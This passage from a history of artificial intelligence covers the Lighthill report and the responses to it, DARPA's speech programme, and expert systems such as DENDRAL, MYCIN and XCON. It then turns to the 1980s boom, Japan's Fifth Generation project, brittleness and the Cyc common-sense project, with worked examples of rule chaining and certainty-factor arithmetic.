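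The clearest loss was the Shakey robot project at the Stanford Research Institute, which ended in 1972. Its builders had done lasting work on planning and vision but had trouble justifying it to a sponsor that now expected something useful. The three big university laboratories kept their DARPA money, but with more conditions.

### Speech understanding at Carnegie Mellon

The speech programme is the hardest of the four cases to call a failure, because it met its targets. ARPA started it in 1971 and planned to spend about $15 million over five years at Carnegie Mellon and several other places. A group led by Newell had set the goals in advance. A system had to understand connected speech from several cooperative speakers, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, and misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences. It was allowed to take a few times as long as the speaker did, on a computer far faster than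 any the laboratories then had.

Carnegie Mellon's Harpy passed in 1976, with a vocabulary of 1,011 words and errors in about 5% of sentences. Its designers had compiled every sentence it could accept into one large network, in which each path gave the sounds of one sentence. As someone spoke, Harpy compared the sounds with the network and kept only the few best-matching paths at each moment, a heuristic that could discard the correct path.

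The fixed network explains why DARPA could be disappointed with a successful system. A user who asked for a document got an answer only if the request was phrased in a way the designers had built into the network. In the usual account, DARPA had hoped for something a pilot could talk to, felt misled and cancelled a contract worth $3 million a year. The encyclopedia article *AI winter* dates DARPA's frustration to 1971–75, and other accounts put the cancellation in 1974. These dates fit badly with a test that took place in 1976. DARPA certainly declined to pay for a second five-year programme, and it did not fund speech research on a similar scale again until the 1980s.

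The goals are partly to blame, because they specified the vocabulary size and the error rate but let the designers choose how restricted the sentences could be. Harpy's designers naturally used that freedom. DARPA's managers could fairly say that they had no usable product, although nobody had asked the researchers for one.

### Lighthill's argument

In Britain the decision concerned AI itself. In 1971 Sir Brian Flowers, the chairman of the Science Research Council, asked Sir James Lighthill for a personal view of the field. Lighthill was a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluids, and he had never worked in AI. He spent about two months reading about the field and writing to people. According to records that Agar found, he charged for 39 days at £12.60 a day. He finished in July 1972, and the council published his survey with four replies in spring 1973.

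Lighthill sorted the field by long-term purpose:

- Category A, advanced automation, aims to replace people at particular jobs, such as reading print, translating, assembling products or working out the structure of a chemical.
- Category C, computer-based research on the central nervous system, builds models that psychologists and neurobiologists can compare with data on people and animals.
- Category B, the "bridge" between them, builds robots. Lighthill used the word for any device or program that imitates human abilities without doing a useful job, so it took in chess programs and SHRDLU as well as machines with cameras and hands.

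Lighthill thought A and C both had clear aims and respectable, if disappointing, results. But A was closer to engineering, and C to biology, than they were to each other. AI was therefore a single field only if B connected them, and B deserved money only if it produced something A or C could use. Lighthill found little that they could. He gave B some credit for new programming languages, but added that ordinary computing laboratories had produced good ones too. He also speculated that men built robots to make up for being unable to bear children.

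Lighthill's main explanation for the disappointments was the combinatorial explosion. If a program has to combine facts in threes to reach a conclusion, there are 161,700 possible groups with 100 facts and about 166 million with 1,000, so ten times as many facts means about a thousand times as much work. If the program may combine any number of facts, each new fact doubles the number of groups. Lighthill argued that general methods must fail on any large body of knowledge for this reason, and that faster computers would not solve the problem.

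Lighthill argued that heuristics were not a general way to avoid the combinatorial explosion, because those that worked contained a great deal of human knowledge about one narrow subject. The best chess programs played like an experienced county club player, and even that depended on people working out how to score a position. He concluded that the programmer supplied the intelligence and the computer supplied speed and reliability. SHRDLU impressed him, and he devoted a postscript to it. But it needed a large computer and very sophisticated programming to hold a slow conversation about blocks on a table, and he thought a wider subject would bring the explosion back.

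Lighthill was right about much of this. Some scientists had written to him in 1972 that a machine with all-purpose intelligence and human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s. He sided with those who expected no such general system in the twentieth century, and none appeared. He also observed that programs succeed when they contain detailed knowledge of one subject, and others soon built expert systems on that principle. His argument was weak where he concluded from slow progress in B that it had no purpose of its own.

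### The replies

McCarthy attacked this step, writing that the three categories left out AI's main scientific work, which was to study problem solving and the representation of knowledge independently of both applications and brains. Chess seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors, so some of what we can learn about looking ahead belongs to neither engineering nor biology. In the reply printed directly after Lighthill's survey, the psychologist Stuart Sutherland proposed that B should stand for "basic" research and argued that most of the ideas used in A and C had come from it.

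Lighthill had also praised an automatic landing system for aircraft, built with conventional engineering, as an example of what AI had to beat. McCarthy pointed out that it relied on radio signals and a runway guaranteed to be clear. He argued that a machine would need AI to find a dirt strip by sight, tell it from a road and avoid cows. This answers the charge that AI was unnecessary, but not the charge that it didn't work, and McCarthy admitted that the techniques were nowhere near ready.

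On the combinatorial explosion, he replied that AI researchers had known about it from the beginning and that heuristics were by definition a way to reduce it. The 1955 Dartmouth proposal supports him, since it already called trying every possible answer inefficient. But eighteen years later researchers still had not overcome the problem, and the first results on NP-completeness were just then giving Lighthill's pessimism a firmer basis than his own arguments had. Sutherland more carefully answered that nobody could yet know how far good heuristics would go with large bodies of knowledge.

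McCarthy called AI "only moderately successful", but thought it was making solid progress, faster than most social sciences and more slowly than many physical sciences. He also bet £250 that a chess program would be much stronger by 1978, and lost.

Michie complained first that Lighthill had not asked McCarthy, Minsky or Nilsson for their opinions. All three were on Lighthill's list of about fifty names, but he had only read their work, although the American effort was at least twenty times the size of the British one. Michie then compared robots to wind tunnels. Engineers build wind tunnels to test theories of aerodynamics, and aerodynamics, not the tunnel, connects aircraft with the flight of birds. He argued that the bridge between A and C was similarly a theory of intelligence, still at a primitive stage, and that robots were the equipment for testing it.

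Michie's account of Lighthill's visit to Edinburgh is less reliable. In 1973 he implied that Lighthill had not asked to see the robot work. In 1990 he wrote that Lighthill had asked to see the robot but had not wanted anybody to run or explain it.

The two sides argued again in June 1973, when McCarthy, Michie and the psychologist Richard Gregory faced Lighthill in a televised debate at the Royal Institution. Groups of American researchers also wrote to Flowers to protest. The council had already withdrawn FREDDY's funding in February, about two months before Lighthill's survey appeared in print.

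### Did the council want an excuse?

Some AI researchers have long suspected that the council commissioned the survey to justify cutting Edinburgh, and the circumstances give them some reason to. Edinburgh was pressing for an expensive American computer, the PDP-10. The council's own computing committee had reviewed the subject in 1972 and recommended more support for machine intelligence. Michie stressed that Flowers had personally commissioned Lighthill after seeing a draft of this review, and that the council never formally replaced its own policy with Lighthill's. The published text also omits all of Lighthill's specific comments on British work.

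Agar, who used Lighthill's papers, confirms part of the suspicion. He found that the council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer, so the survey was less independent than it looked. The Royal Society's *brain boxes* (2025) accepts this finding and calls the steer "quite a strong" one. But Agar puts more weight on Lighthill's belief, held throughout his career, that the best research stays close to practical problems. In the 1950s Lighthill delayed a founding paper on jet noise by sixteen months to rewrite it for engine designers. Someone with this outlook would have been hard on category B even without the council's steer.

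The two explanations are compatible, because Flowers did not have to dictate a conclusion if he chose a reviewer whose opinions on research were well known. The three categories even have a precedent in Michie's own work. In a survey from the mid-1960s, he had drawn computing and brain research as the two ends of a dumb-bell, joined by a bridge with a question mark on it. Agar thinks Lighthill's scheme must derive from this drawing.

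Not everyone who defended AI defended Edinburgh. Sutherland judged that Britain had little first-class basic work and was about seven years behind the leading American laboratories. He advised against spending a large sum, such as £1 million, at once, but he wanted generous long-term support for anybody good enough, including a PDP-10 computer. Lighthill's survey gave the council no reason to try this. In a 1982 letter, Lighthill claimed that his intervention had helped AI at Edinburgh flourish, partly because Michie had "moved to the sidelines".

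Michie remembered that funding collapsed and many researchers left, the most gifted first. Geoffrey Hinton, who took his doctorate at Edinburgh in the 1970s, moved to the United States after struggling to find support in Britain. The British government did not put substantial new money into the field until the Alvey programme of the 1980s, whose officials avoided the term "artificial intelligence" and funded the work under the name "intelligent knowledge-based systems".

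## Expert systems: how they worked and why companies bought them

Lighthill had observed that AI programs succeed when they contain detailed knowledge of one subject. Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, had been applying that principle at Stanford since the mid-1960s. His group's programs became the model for expert systems, and companies began to buy them in the early 1980s.

### DENDRAL and the turn to knowledge

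Feigenbaum and Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist, started DENDRAL to work out the structure of organic molecules. It relied mainly on data from a mass spectrometer, which breaks up a sample with high-energy electrons and measures the masses of the fragments. Chemists often know which atoms a molecule contains but not how those atoms are connected. Six carbon and fourteen hydrogen atoms can form five different molecules, while twenty carbon and forty-two hydrogen atoms can form 366,319.

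DENDRAL used chemists' knowledge to exclude most of the possible structures before it generated any. One of its rules was about ketones, molecules in which a carbon and an oxygen atom form a group with a mass of 28 between two other parts. A ketone tends to break on one side of this group or the other, and either break can leave a fragment that contains the group. The masses of these two fragments add up to the mass of the molecule plus 28, because both include the group. Butanone, for example, has a mass of 72 and produces fragments of 43 and 57, which add up to 100. If DENDRAL found such a pair and a few further checks passed, it generated only structures that contained the group.

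*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter of a book by members of the Stanford group, calls DENDRAL the first AI program to emphasise specialised knowledge over general methods. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, calls it the first expert system. By 1983 this emphasis on knowledge had reached textbooks. One by Elaine Rich, quoted by Haigh in *Communications of the ACM*, lists "intelligence requires knowledge" among the few firm results of AI's first twenty years.

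Accepting this lesson also meant giving up much of the hope behind GPS, because Feigenbaum's approach relied mainly on knowledge that people supplied for each subject. A later program, Meta-DENDRAL, learned some of its rules from examples of spectra, but most builders of expert systems got their rules by interviewing specialists.

### Rules, working memory and chaining

The Stanford group rewrote much of DENDRAL's knowledge as production rules of the form "if these conditions hold, then do this or conclude that". Newell had brought the idea into AI from work on formal languages and had discussed it with Feigenbaum in the 1960s. Babylonian tablets catalogued by about 650 BC already contained thousands of rules in this form, including medical ones that connected symptoms with outcomes.

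An expert system has three main parts:

- The knowledge base contains the rules, along with general facts about the subject.
- The working memory contains the facts of the present case, including the conclusions reached so far.
- The inference engine is the general program that compares the rules with the working memory and applies those that fit.

The engine can work in either direction. Suppose it has the rule that anyone who owns a dog needs a licence, and a second rule that anyone who needs a licence owes £10. In forward chaining, the engine starts from the facts about Ann and Rex, concludes that she needs a licence, and then concludes that she owes £10. In backward chaining, it starts from a question, such as whether Ann owes £10. It uses the second rule to work back to whether she needs a licence, and then the first to work back to whether she owns a dog. If no rule can settle that,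 the program asks the clerk.

Backward chaining suits a consultation, because the program prompts the user only for facts relevant to its goal. Forward chaining suits tasks such as assembling a machine from a list of parts, where the facts are known at the start and there are too many possible results to test each as a goal.

### A consultation with MYCIN

MYCIN, which the Stanford group began in 1972, advised doctors on antibiotics. It grew out of a plan for a program that would monitor prescriptions and warn of bad ones. The planners realised that such a program would need as much knowledge as a specialist, so it might as well give advice directly. Edward Shortliffe, a medical student, wrote MYCIN for his doctorate, with rules from two Stanford physicians. *Details of the Consultation System* describes the 1975 version, which had 200 rules.

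Every consultation was an attempt to apply a single rule, number 092. A simplified case takes only two more:

1. Rule 092 tells MYCIN to choose drugs if some organism requires treatment. MYCIN therefore has to find out whether any does.
2. Rule 090 states that an organism requires treatment if it is associated with significant disease. MYCIN has no organisms on record yet, so it asks whether the laboratory has found any. The doctor enters one. MYCIN now has to find out whether it is significant.
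3. Rule 038 states that an organism is probably significant if it comes from a part of the body that is normally sterile. No rule can work out where the sample came from, so MYCIN asks, and the doctor types "blood".
4. Blood is on MYCIN's list of sterile sites, so rule 038 applies and the organism is probably significant. By rule 090 it requires treatment, and by rule 092 MYCIN goes on to choose drugs.

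If the doctor had typed "throat", rule 038 would have failed and MYCIN would have tried its other rules about significance. In a real consultation, rule 092 also made it consider organisms that the laboratory had not found. The order of the rules was arbitrary, so the order of the questions was too, and it annoyed doctors when the basic questions did not come first. Shortliffe therefore made the program ask a few standard questions as soon as the doctor entered a new organism.

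MYCIN chose drugs based on the likely identity of the organism. For *Pseudomonas*, a dangerous bacterium, one rule listed a 0.96 probability that a sample from Stanford's hospital would be sensitive to gentamicin and a 0.65 probability for carbenicillin. MYCIN then rejected drugs that were unsafe for the patient and searched for the smallest number that would cover all the likely organisms. If the doctor had already started a drug that might work, MYCIN did not require a change.

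### The arithmetic of certainty

The two physicians said that a finding "suggests" a conclusion or "lends credence to" it, and rarely that it proved one. MYCIN therefore attached a certainty factor to each conclusion, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), with 0 for no evidence either way.

One rule gives a certainty of 0.7 that an organism is a streptococcus if it meets three conditions: a standard dye stains it, it is round, and it grows in chains. Suppose the doctor is sure of the first two but less sure about the chains, and types "chains (8)", which MYCIN reads as 0.8. A rule is only as strong as its weakest condition, so the evidence as a whole counts as 0.8. MYCIN multiplies this by the certainty of the rule:

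0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56

If the weakest condition had been at 0.2 or below, MYCIN would have ignored the rule. This threshold kept it from asking the doctor a series of questions about an unlikely possibility.

When two rules support the same conclusion with certainties X and Y, the combined certainty is X + Y × (1 − X). With 0.6 and 0.5, that makes:

0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8

The first rule leaves a gap of 0.4 to full certainty, and the second closes half of it, bringing the total to 0.8. The order of the rules doesn't matter, since 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 is also 0.8, and the total can never exceed 1.

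Conflicting evidence caused more trouble. At first MYCIN combined the evidence for and against a conclusion separately, then subtracted the second total from the first. Eight or nine fairly strong rules could bring the support to 0.999, but a single contrary rule of 0.8 then cut the result to 0.199, just below the threshold, and MYCIN ignored the conclusion. In about 1977 the group began to divide the difference by 1 minus the smaller of the two totals. The same example then gives 0.199 ÷ 0.2, or more than 0.99, so a single contrary rule could no longer cancel many supporting ones.

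Certainty factors differ from probabilities. If the probability that an organism is a streptococcus is 0.7, the probability that it is something else is 0.3, whereas MYCIN would give "something else" a certainty of −0.7. Some of the numbers also reflected how harmful a mistake would be. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the Stanford book, the rule about *Pseudomonas* in burned patients gave it extra weight because the infection is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. The group had started with probability theory, but some members preferred a method that needed only one number per rule from experts. The resulting method was inconsistent, because the original definition of certainty factors contradicts the formulas for combining them, as *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* shows.

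MYCIN did as well as specialists in a blinded evaluation, but it never went into routine use. Its most influential part was its inference engine, which contained no medical knowledge.

### EMYCIN and the empty shell

MYCIN's rules were separate from its inference engine, so the group could remove the medical knowledge and keep the rest. They called the result EMYCIN, for "essential" or "empty" MYCIN. Somebody who wanted an expert system on another subject could enter new rules and use the same engine, certainty arithmetic and way of asking questions. A program with an engine but no knowledge is called a shell.

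*A Domain-Independent Production-Rule System for Consultation Programs* (van Melle, 1979) reported that people had used EMYCIN to build systems in several areas of medicine and one of engineering. One medical system interpreted lung function tests, and the engineering system advised on how to analyse the stresses in a structure. But EMYCIN was suited only to consultations, in which a program gathers facts about a case and chooses among conclusions listed in advance. *The Emycin Manual* (van Melle, Scott and colleagues) therefore describes it as a tool for "one class" of expert programs.

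A shell was an attractive product for a software company, which could sell the same program to a bank and a hospital. The customer still had to supply the rules, which were the expensive part.

### XCON at Digital Equipment

John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon wrote the system that persuaded companies to invest. He built it for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a large computer manufacturer, without using a shell like EMYCIN. He called it R1, and DEC called it XCON, for "expert configurer".

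DEC let customers choose the parts of their computers, so nearly every order was different. A typical VAX-11/780, the model McDermott started with, had about 90 components, chosen from some 420 that DEC supported. Somebody had to check that each order was complete, add missing cables and other parts, and work out where everything went. DEC had tried several times to write a conventional program to do this and failed.

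McDermott recounts in *The Formative Years* that the project began in December 1978, when he and a colleague proposed an expert system to the responsible manager, who wanted to believe them but would not pay. They offered to build a prototype first. McDermott spent a few days learning the job, read two manuals and by April 1979 had a program with about 250 rules that handled simple orders correctly. He guessed that it had about half the knowledge it needed, but it had only a third. He then spent five months showing its output to DEC's experts and writing rules to correct the mistakes, which brought the total to about 750 rules.

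The inference engine worked by forward chaining. For example, one rule made the program check for space on a panel once it had picked a certain kind of circuit board, determined how many slots the board needed and found enough free ones. If several rules applied, the engine preferred a rule that used all the facts another used and more, on the assumption that the more specific rule was meant for the case. In the licence example, a rule for guide dogs would take precedence over the rule for dogs in general.

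Configuring an order took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three options at each, so a blind search would have had 3¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁷, possible sequences to consider. XCON hardly searched, because in all but one subtask its rules contained enough knowledge to pick an acceptable step every time. This was the strongest practical evidence yet for Feigenbaum's view that knowledge could replace search.

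In the autumn of 1979, six experts checked XCON's work on 50 recent orders. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to correct and most in details that human configurers did not work out. DEC began using XCON regularly in January 1980. *R1* (McDermott, 1980) reported that the system had 772 rules in June, 480 of them about configuration and the rest for general housekeeping. Within four years it had more than 3,000.

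Accounts differ on how easy it was to add knowledge to XCON. McDermott wrote that it was straightforward once he had got the knowledge from the experts. A reader commenting on *AI memories*, a memoir of the industry, said they had helped bring XCON into DEC and recalled that new rules often sent the program into an endless loop, which took hours to trace. By their account, the programmers eventually forced the rules to run in a fixed order. This is one person's memory, but it describes a common problem with rules that are supposed to be independent of each other.

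DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. The company knew its own costs, but it also benefited from a reputation for advanced technology, and it is unclear whether the figure accounts for the growing staff who maintained the rules. *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* gives a lower estimate of $25 million a year, apparently for XCON alone, and reports that XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with an accuracy of 95 to 98%. Either sum was far more than the cost of the first version, which took less than a year of one person's work.

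XCON was a poor guide to what other companies could expect, because its task was unusually well suited to an expert system. The parts had exact descriptions, the experts could tell a right answer from a wrong one, and the program did a complete job that had been holding up deliveries. McDermott thought he had also been lucky in the choice of computer, which made the task "a perfect size". DEC's older PDP-11 range had more than ten times as many components and vaguer rules for combining them. He wrote that if he had begun with the PDP-11, DEC would probably never have adopted the program.

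### The boom

Other successes added to the excitement. PROSPECTOR, from the Stanford Research Institute, advised geologists on where to look for ore. It updated the odds of a deposit with each new finding, a method closer to probability theory than MYCIN's. American Express used an expert system to support credit decisions, and airlines tried such systems for scheduling and maintenance. *AI memories* also describes a man from United Airlines who told a small conference in 1984 that a fare-setting system was earning the company over $100 million a year. Some of the audience wondered whether he had misspoken, and United did not discuss the subject publicly again for a long time.

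A company wanted copies of knowledge that only a few employees had and that it might lose when they left. Feigenbaum told companies that a few hundred well-chosen rules were enough to match a good professional. That was roughly true of MYCIN, which eventually had about 500 rules, but XCON soon needed many more.

Start-ups formed to meet the demand, selling shells and the services of knowledge engineers, who interviewed experts and wrote the rules. The best known were Teknowledge (which sold a descendant of EMYCIN), IntelliCorp, Inference Corporation and the Carnegie Group (which McDermott helped to found). Feigenbaum co-founded three companies. Peter Hart, who had worked on PROSPECTOR and started a company himself, remembered new firms appearing "at the rate of what seemed like one a week". Large companies, including IBM, General Electric, General Motors and the oil services company Schlumberger,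 built systems for their own use.

The third business was hardware. Most AI programs were written in Lisp, which ran slowly on ordinary computers. Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., two companies that came out of MIT, sold expensive workstations with processors designed for Lisp, and Texas Instruments and Xerox followed. The machines came with excellent tools for writing and correcting programs, which mattered to people who changed their rules every day.

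Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, gives the usual estimate of investment as about $1 billion in 1985 alone. This figure is rough and does not measure what the start-ups earned. *AI memories*, a memoir, describes an industry that never grew very large and whose main vendors did not prosper. Both accounts can be true because much of the money went into companies' own AI departments. The memoir also reports that Teknowledge's standard demonstration was a program with about 40 rules that chose a wine to go with a meal, and that the company said it could not afford to build a more serious one.

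Sellers of expert systems usually promised that a program would do one specialist's job, or part of it, more cheaply and consistently. Hardly anybody in this market was buying or selling human-level AI, and Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM that people often promoted "expert systems" as a less controversial name than "artificial intelligence". A program that did only a small part of a job could be worth little. Senator points out that diagnosis takes up only a fraction of a doctor's time, so a program that diagnoses well saves the doctor little time.

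### Japan's Fifth Generation and the response

Governments had larger ambitions. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to build a new type of computer for reasoning with knowledge. It eventually cost about 54 billion yen, or some $400 million. The planners hoped that people could talk to the machines in ordinary language, and that the machines would translate, interpret pictures and draw conclusions. They came closer than anyone else in the boom to promising human-level AI.

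The design relied on logic programming. A program in Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, is a list of facts and rules much like those about dog licences. The user asks a question, and the machine tries to prove an answer by backward chaining. Many processors can try different rules at the same time. The project aimed for up to a billion inferences a second, when existing computers could do 100,000 at most. That would have been 10,000 times as fast, but a blind search with ten choices at each step would have gone only four steps deeper in the same time. Faster machines could help a program that already had good knowledge but could not make up for missing knowledge.

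The project had built working parallel computers by 1992. By then ordinary computers had become much faster and cheaper, and few people outside the project had a use for the parallel ones. Computers still could not hold a conversation in everyday language.

Japan's Fifth Generation project had a greater effect abroad than at home, long before anyone could judge its results. Japanese firms had already overtaken American ones in televisions and motorcycles. Feigenbaum warned that computers would be next unless the United States started "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future". He knew the technology as well as anyone, but he also had a stake in companies that sold it.

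Britain answered in 1983 with the Alvey programme, which planned to spend £350 million over five years. The government would pay £200 million and industry the rest. The programme covered chips, software engineering and better ways for people to use computers, as well as knowledge-based systems. The European Community set up a similar programme, ESPRIT. In the United States, competing computer and electronics companies pooled research in the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), with the government's encouragement. DARPA also returned to AI on a large scale, with plans for military systems.

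## Brittleness, the knowledge acquisition bottleneck and Cyc

Companies that relied on expert systems found that the programs failed on cases their builders had not foreseen, and that getting knowledge into them took far more work than the demonstrations had suggested. Doug Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, thought a lack of common sense caused both problems. In 1984 he started a project called Cyc (from "encyclopedia") to write common sense down, and he worked on it until he died in 2023.

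### A car with measles

A brittle system fails suddenly, often without warning, on cases slightly outside those its builders had in mind. McCarthy described the problem in 1983, writing that expert systems were difficult to extend beyond their original scope and usually "do not recognize their own limitations" (quoted in Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, *CYC*, 1985).

McCarthy's second point separates brittleness from ordinary error. Confusing two bacteria that its rules covered would have been an ordinary error for MYCIN. The program might have reported a low certainty, and its builders could have found the faulty rule. In a brittle failure, the case lies outside the rules, but the program doesn't detect this. It applies the rules as usual, and its answer looks just like a good one. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) noted in *Expert Systems* that systems like MYCIN contained explicit knowledge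 about their task, but often no statement of its limits.

Lenat's favourite example was about a program that diagnosed skin diseases. *Common Sense Reasoning* (Panton, Matuszek and colleagues, 2006) gives a version in which the patient is a 1969 Chevrolet. The program asks whether there are spots on the body. The user answers that there are, that they are reddish-brown and that there are no more on the trunk than elsewhere, and the program concludes that the patient has measles.

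Every answer was true of the car. "Body" and "trunk" name parts of a car as well as parts of a person, and the program only compared the answers with its rules. Three more statements would have stopped the diagnosis: a Chevrolet is a car, cars are inanimate, and inanimate objects don't get diseases. To give the right answer, the program would also have needed the facts that car bodies are metal, that wet metal may rust and that rust is reddish-brown. A dermatologist would not think to mention any of these facts in an interview.

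The story is only an illustration. Panton and colleagues do not name the program, and no doctor would ask it about a car. A programmer could also fix this fault by adding an initial question about whether the patient is human. In their other example, which is more realistic and harder to guard against, a program approves a car loan for an eighteen-year-old applicant who is recorded as having been in the same job for twenty years. Each number is acceptable on its own, so checking them separately would not catch the mistake, which is probably a typing error. It is obvious only to somebody who knows that people don't start work before they are born. Similarly, a typist who swaps a patient's age and weight could cause a dangerous dose.

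### Why knowledge was slow to enter

In 1977 Feigenbaum described getting knowledge from experts into programs as the bottleneck in building expert systems. People came to call this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. It had several causes, and better interviews with experts could help with only some of them.

Much of an expert's skill is tacit, meaning that the expert uses it but cannot state it on request. *Interaction with Expert*, a set of course notes from the University of Texas at Austin, describes a program that considered a 17-year-old girl with a persistent fever, headache and heart symptoms. It listed lung cancer first, with a certainty of 0.81, but the correct diagnosis was endocarditis, an infection of the heart. The physician advising the builders agreed that the symptoms fitted lung cancer, but said that nobody would expect it in so young a patient. He had not mentioned this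 earlier because no case had called for it. The builders then added rules about age and cancer. Experts spot such mistakes quickly, but only after someone runs a case that produces one.

Experts also disagree. Suppose one specialist gives a rule of MYCIN's kind a certainty of 0.7, another gives it 0.4, and the evidence in a case has a certainty of 0.4. The rule then supports its conclusion at 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 with the first specialist's number and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 with the second's. MYCIN's threshold was 0.2, so any later rule that depended on this conclusion would apply only with the first number. More interviews would not settle which specialist was right. Somebody who worked briefly on Cyc recalled that its botanists often puzzled over how to express what they knew, and took the questions they could not agree on to Lenat, who decided.

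Even correct rules can interfere with each other. Because XCON gave priority to more specific rules, a new rule could stop an old one from applying even if nobody had changed the old one. XCON grew eightfold, from 772 rules in 1980 to 6,200 in 1987, while the number of possible pairs of rules grew about 65-fold, from about 298,000 to about 19 million. The rules in most pairs never affect each other, but a programmer who changes a rule has to find out which other rules interact with it.

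Finally, rules go out of date as the world changes. DEC kept introducing new computers and parts, and *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, 1987) reports that about half of XCON's rules changed every year. That is some 3,100 rules, or about twelve every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, and DEC was rewriting it in RIME, a new rule language designed to make maintenance easier.

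According to Haigh in Communications of the ACM, DEC had 59 technical staff in 1989 maintaining all the expert systems it used internally, including XCON. Even at $200,000 a year each, the staff would have cost under $12 million, well below the savings that DEC claimed. But DEC could have learned almost nothing about the cost of upkeep from XCON's prototype, which was mostly one person's work. A company with smaller savings could easily have lost money even if its expert system worked.

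### Lenat's argument for writing down common sense

Lenat had made his name with programs that searched for discoveries on their own, including EURISKO. They began well but soon ran out of new ideas, and he concluded that they contained too little knowledge. His argument for Cyc has five steps:

1. When specialist knowledge does not cover a case, people fall back on general knowledge, or on analogies with other subjects. A doctor who is stuck may think of an infection as an invading army and try to contain it.
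2. Expert systems have no general knowledge to fall back on, which makes them brittle.
3. Programs cannot get this knowledge from books. Writers leave it out because every reader already has it, and a program would need it to understand what they do write.
4. The more a system contains, the more easily it can learn, because it can connect new facts with similar ones.
5. People must therefore enter a large body of common sense by hand, after which the system can learn the rest by reading.

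Panton and colleagues illustrate the third step with the sentence "The police arrested the protestors because they feared violence." "They" refers to the police, but would refer to the protestors if "feared" were replaced with "advocated". As with Winograd's bottle of Coke, grammar alone does not determine the meaning.

The fourth step was Lenat's answer to the acquisition bottleneck. Knowledge engineers already saved time by copying a similar rule and editing it. A system with a few hundred rules often had nothing similar enough to copy, but Lenat and colleagues expected a very large one usually to contain a close match. They also hoped Cyc would do part of the editing. If it contained a military rule about using infiltrators to weaken an enemy from within, it could propose a medical version, with bacteria in place of soldiers.

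### How Cyc represents and uses knowledge

Lenat started Cyc at MCC, an American research consortium. The team planned to encode encyclopedia articles, but decided that Cyc needed the knowledge that encyclopedia writers take for granted. To understand that somebody assassinated President Lincoln, a reader must know that presidents have to be alive and that nobody can assassinate a chair. One example in Lenat (1995) is that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

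The team wrote these facts in CycL, a language that extends formal logic. A simple assertion looks like this:

`(#$genls #$Dog #$Mammal)`

The sign #$ marks a term in Cyc's vocabulary, and "genls" means that everything in the first collection also belongs to the second, so the line states that all dogs are mammals.

Events take more work to represent, because a relation called "give", with places for a giver, a receiver and a gift, has no place for the date. In CycL, the event has its own name, and authors can add as many statements about it as they like, such as that John was the giver and that it happened in August.

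Most general statements have exceptions, so Cyc gives each assertion one of five truth values: true without exception, true by default, unknown, false by default, or false without exception. "Dogs have four legs" is true by default, and remains so even though some dogs have lost a leg. When arguments conflict, the inference engine weighs them and, other things being equal, prefers a rule without exceptions.

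A collection of millions of assertions will also contain contradictions. A father may tell his child that Dracula is a vampire, then that vampires don't exist. Both statements are right, one about fiction and the other about the real world. Cyc handles this with microtheories, contexts that each hold a set of assertions. Assertions must be consistent within a microtheory but can contradict those in other microtheories. Microtheories also shorten searches, since Cyc can skip those irrelevant to a question. But people adding a fact also had to choose a microtheory for it. By 2010 there were more than 20,000 microtheories, and choosing the right one could take a trained person several minutes.

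The inference engine had to find the few useful assertions. The combinatorial explosion made a general theorem prover too slow for this, so the team added special-purpose modules, each fast on one kind of problem. There were two modules in 1986, twenty by 1990 and eventually more than 1,100. By 2010 the team had switched off the most general one, because Cyc ran faster without it. The combinatorial explosion had also led Feigenbaum's group to rely on specialised knowledge.

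Cyc could prove that the Earth can't run a marathon by using the rule that inanimate objects can't run marathons. The skin disease program lacked this kind of reasoning. But Cyc made mistakes similar to that program's wherever its knowledge had a gap. In an early case, it concluded that a bronze statue was still a statue after it had been melted down. Cyc contained the fact that bronze remains bronze when it melts, but nobody had thought to add that a statue has to keep its shape.

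### The predictions and the bill

Lenat compared Cyc to a pump that people had to prime by hand before it would run on its own. *Cyc*, Liu's 2025 archival history, collects Lenat's statements about when Cyc would reach that point.

| Date | What Lenat expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | The team would encode 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 1993 | It changed the plan to cover what encyclopedias leave out |
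| 1990 | Cyc would contain enough by 1995 to learn mainly by reading | People still entered the knowledge |
| 1995 | Cyc would learn by reading and by making discoveries within about ten years | In 2006 its automatic translations from English into CycL were right about half the time |
| 2001 | With the public's help, Cyc would reach 100 million assertions by 2007, about what a typical person knows | It had about 30 million some twenty years later |
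| 2016 | Cyc was essentially done, apart from specialist knowledge | In 2023 people were still checking each new axiom by hand |

These failures count for more than Simon's missed dates, because Lenat had a specific mechanism in mind and said roughly how much knowledge would trigger it. In about 1991 he expected this to happen at 10 million facts. Cyc passed that number long ago, and Liu estimates that the cost of an assertion fell from about $5 before 2010 to $0.70 after 2015. That could be a sign that the mechanism was starting to work, but Liu points out that many of the later assertions probably came from business rules that customers had already written down, which are easier to encode.

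Liu estimates that Cyc took $200 million and 2,000 person-years to reach about 30 million assertions. The number of assertions is a poor measure of how much common sense Cyc contains. In the project's early years, the team estimated that writing and testing one rule took about 80 minutes. At that rate, 30 million rules would have taken some 20,000 person-years, ten times Liu's figure. Most of the assertions must therefore be much simpler than those rules, or have come from faster methods.

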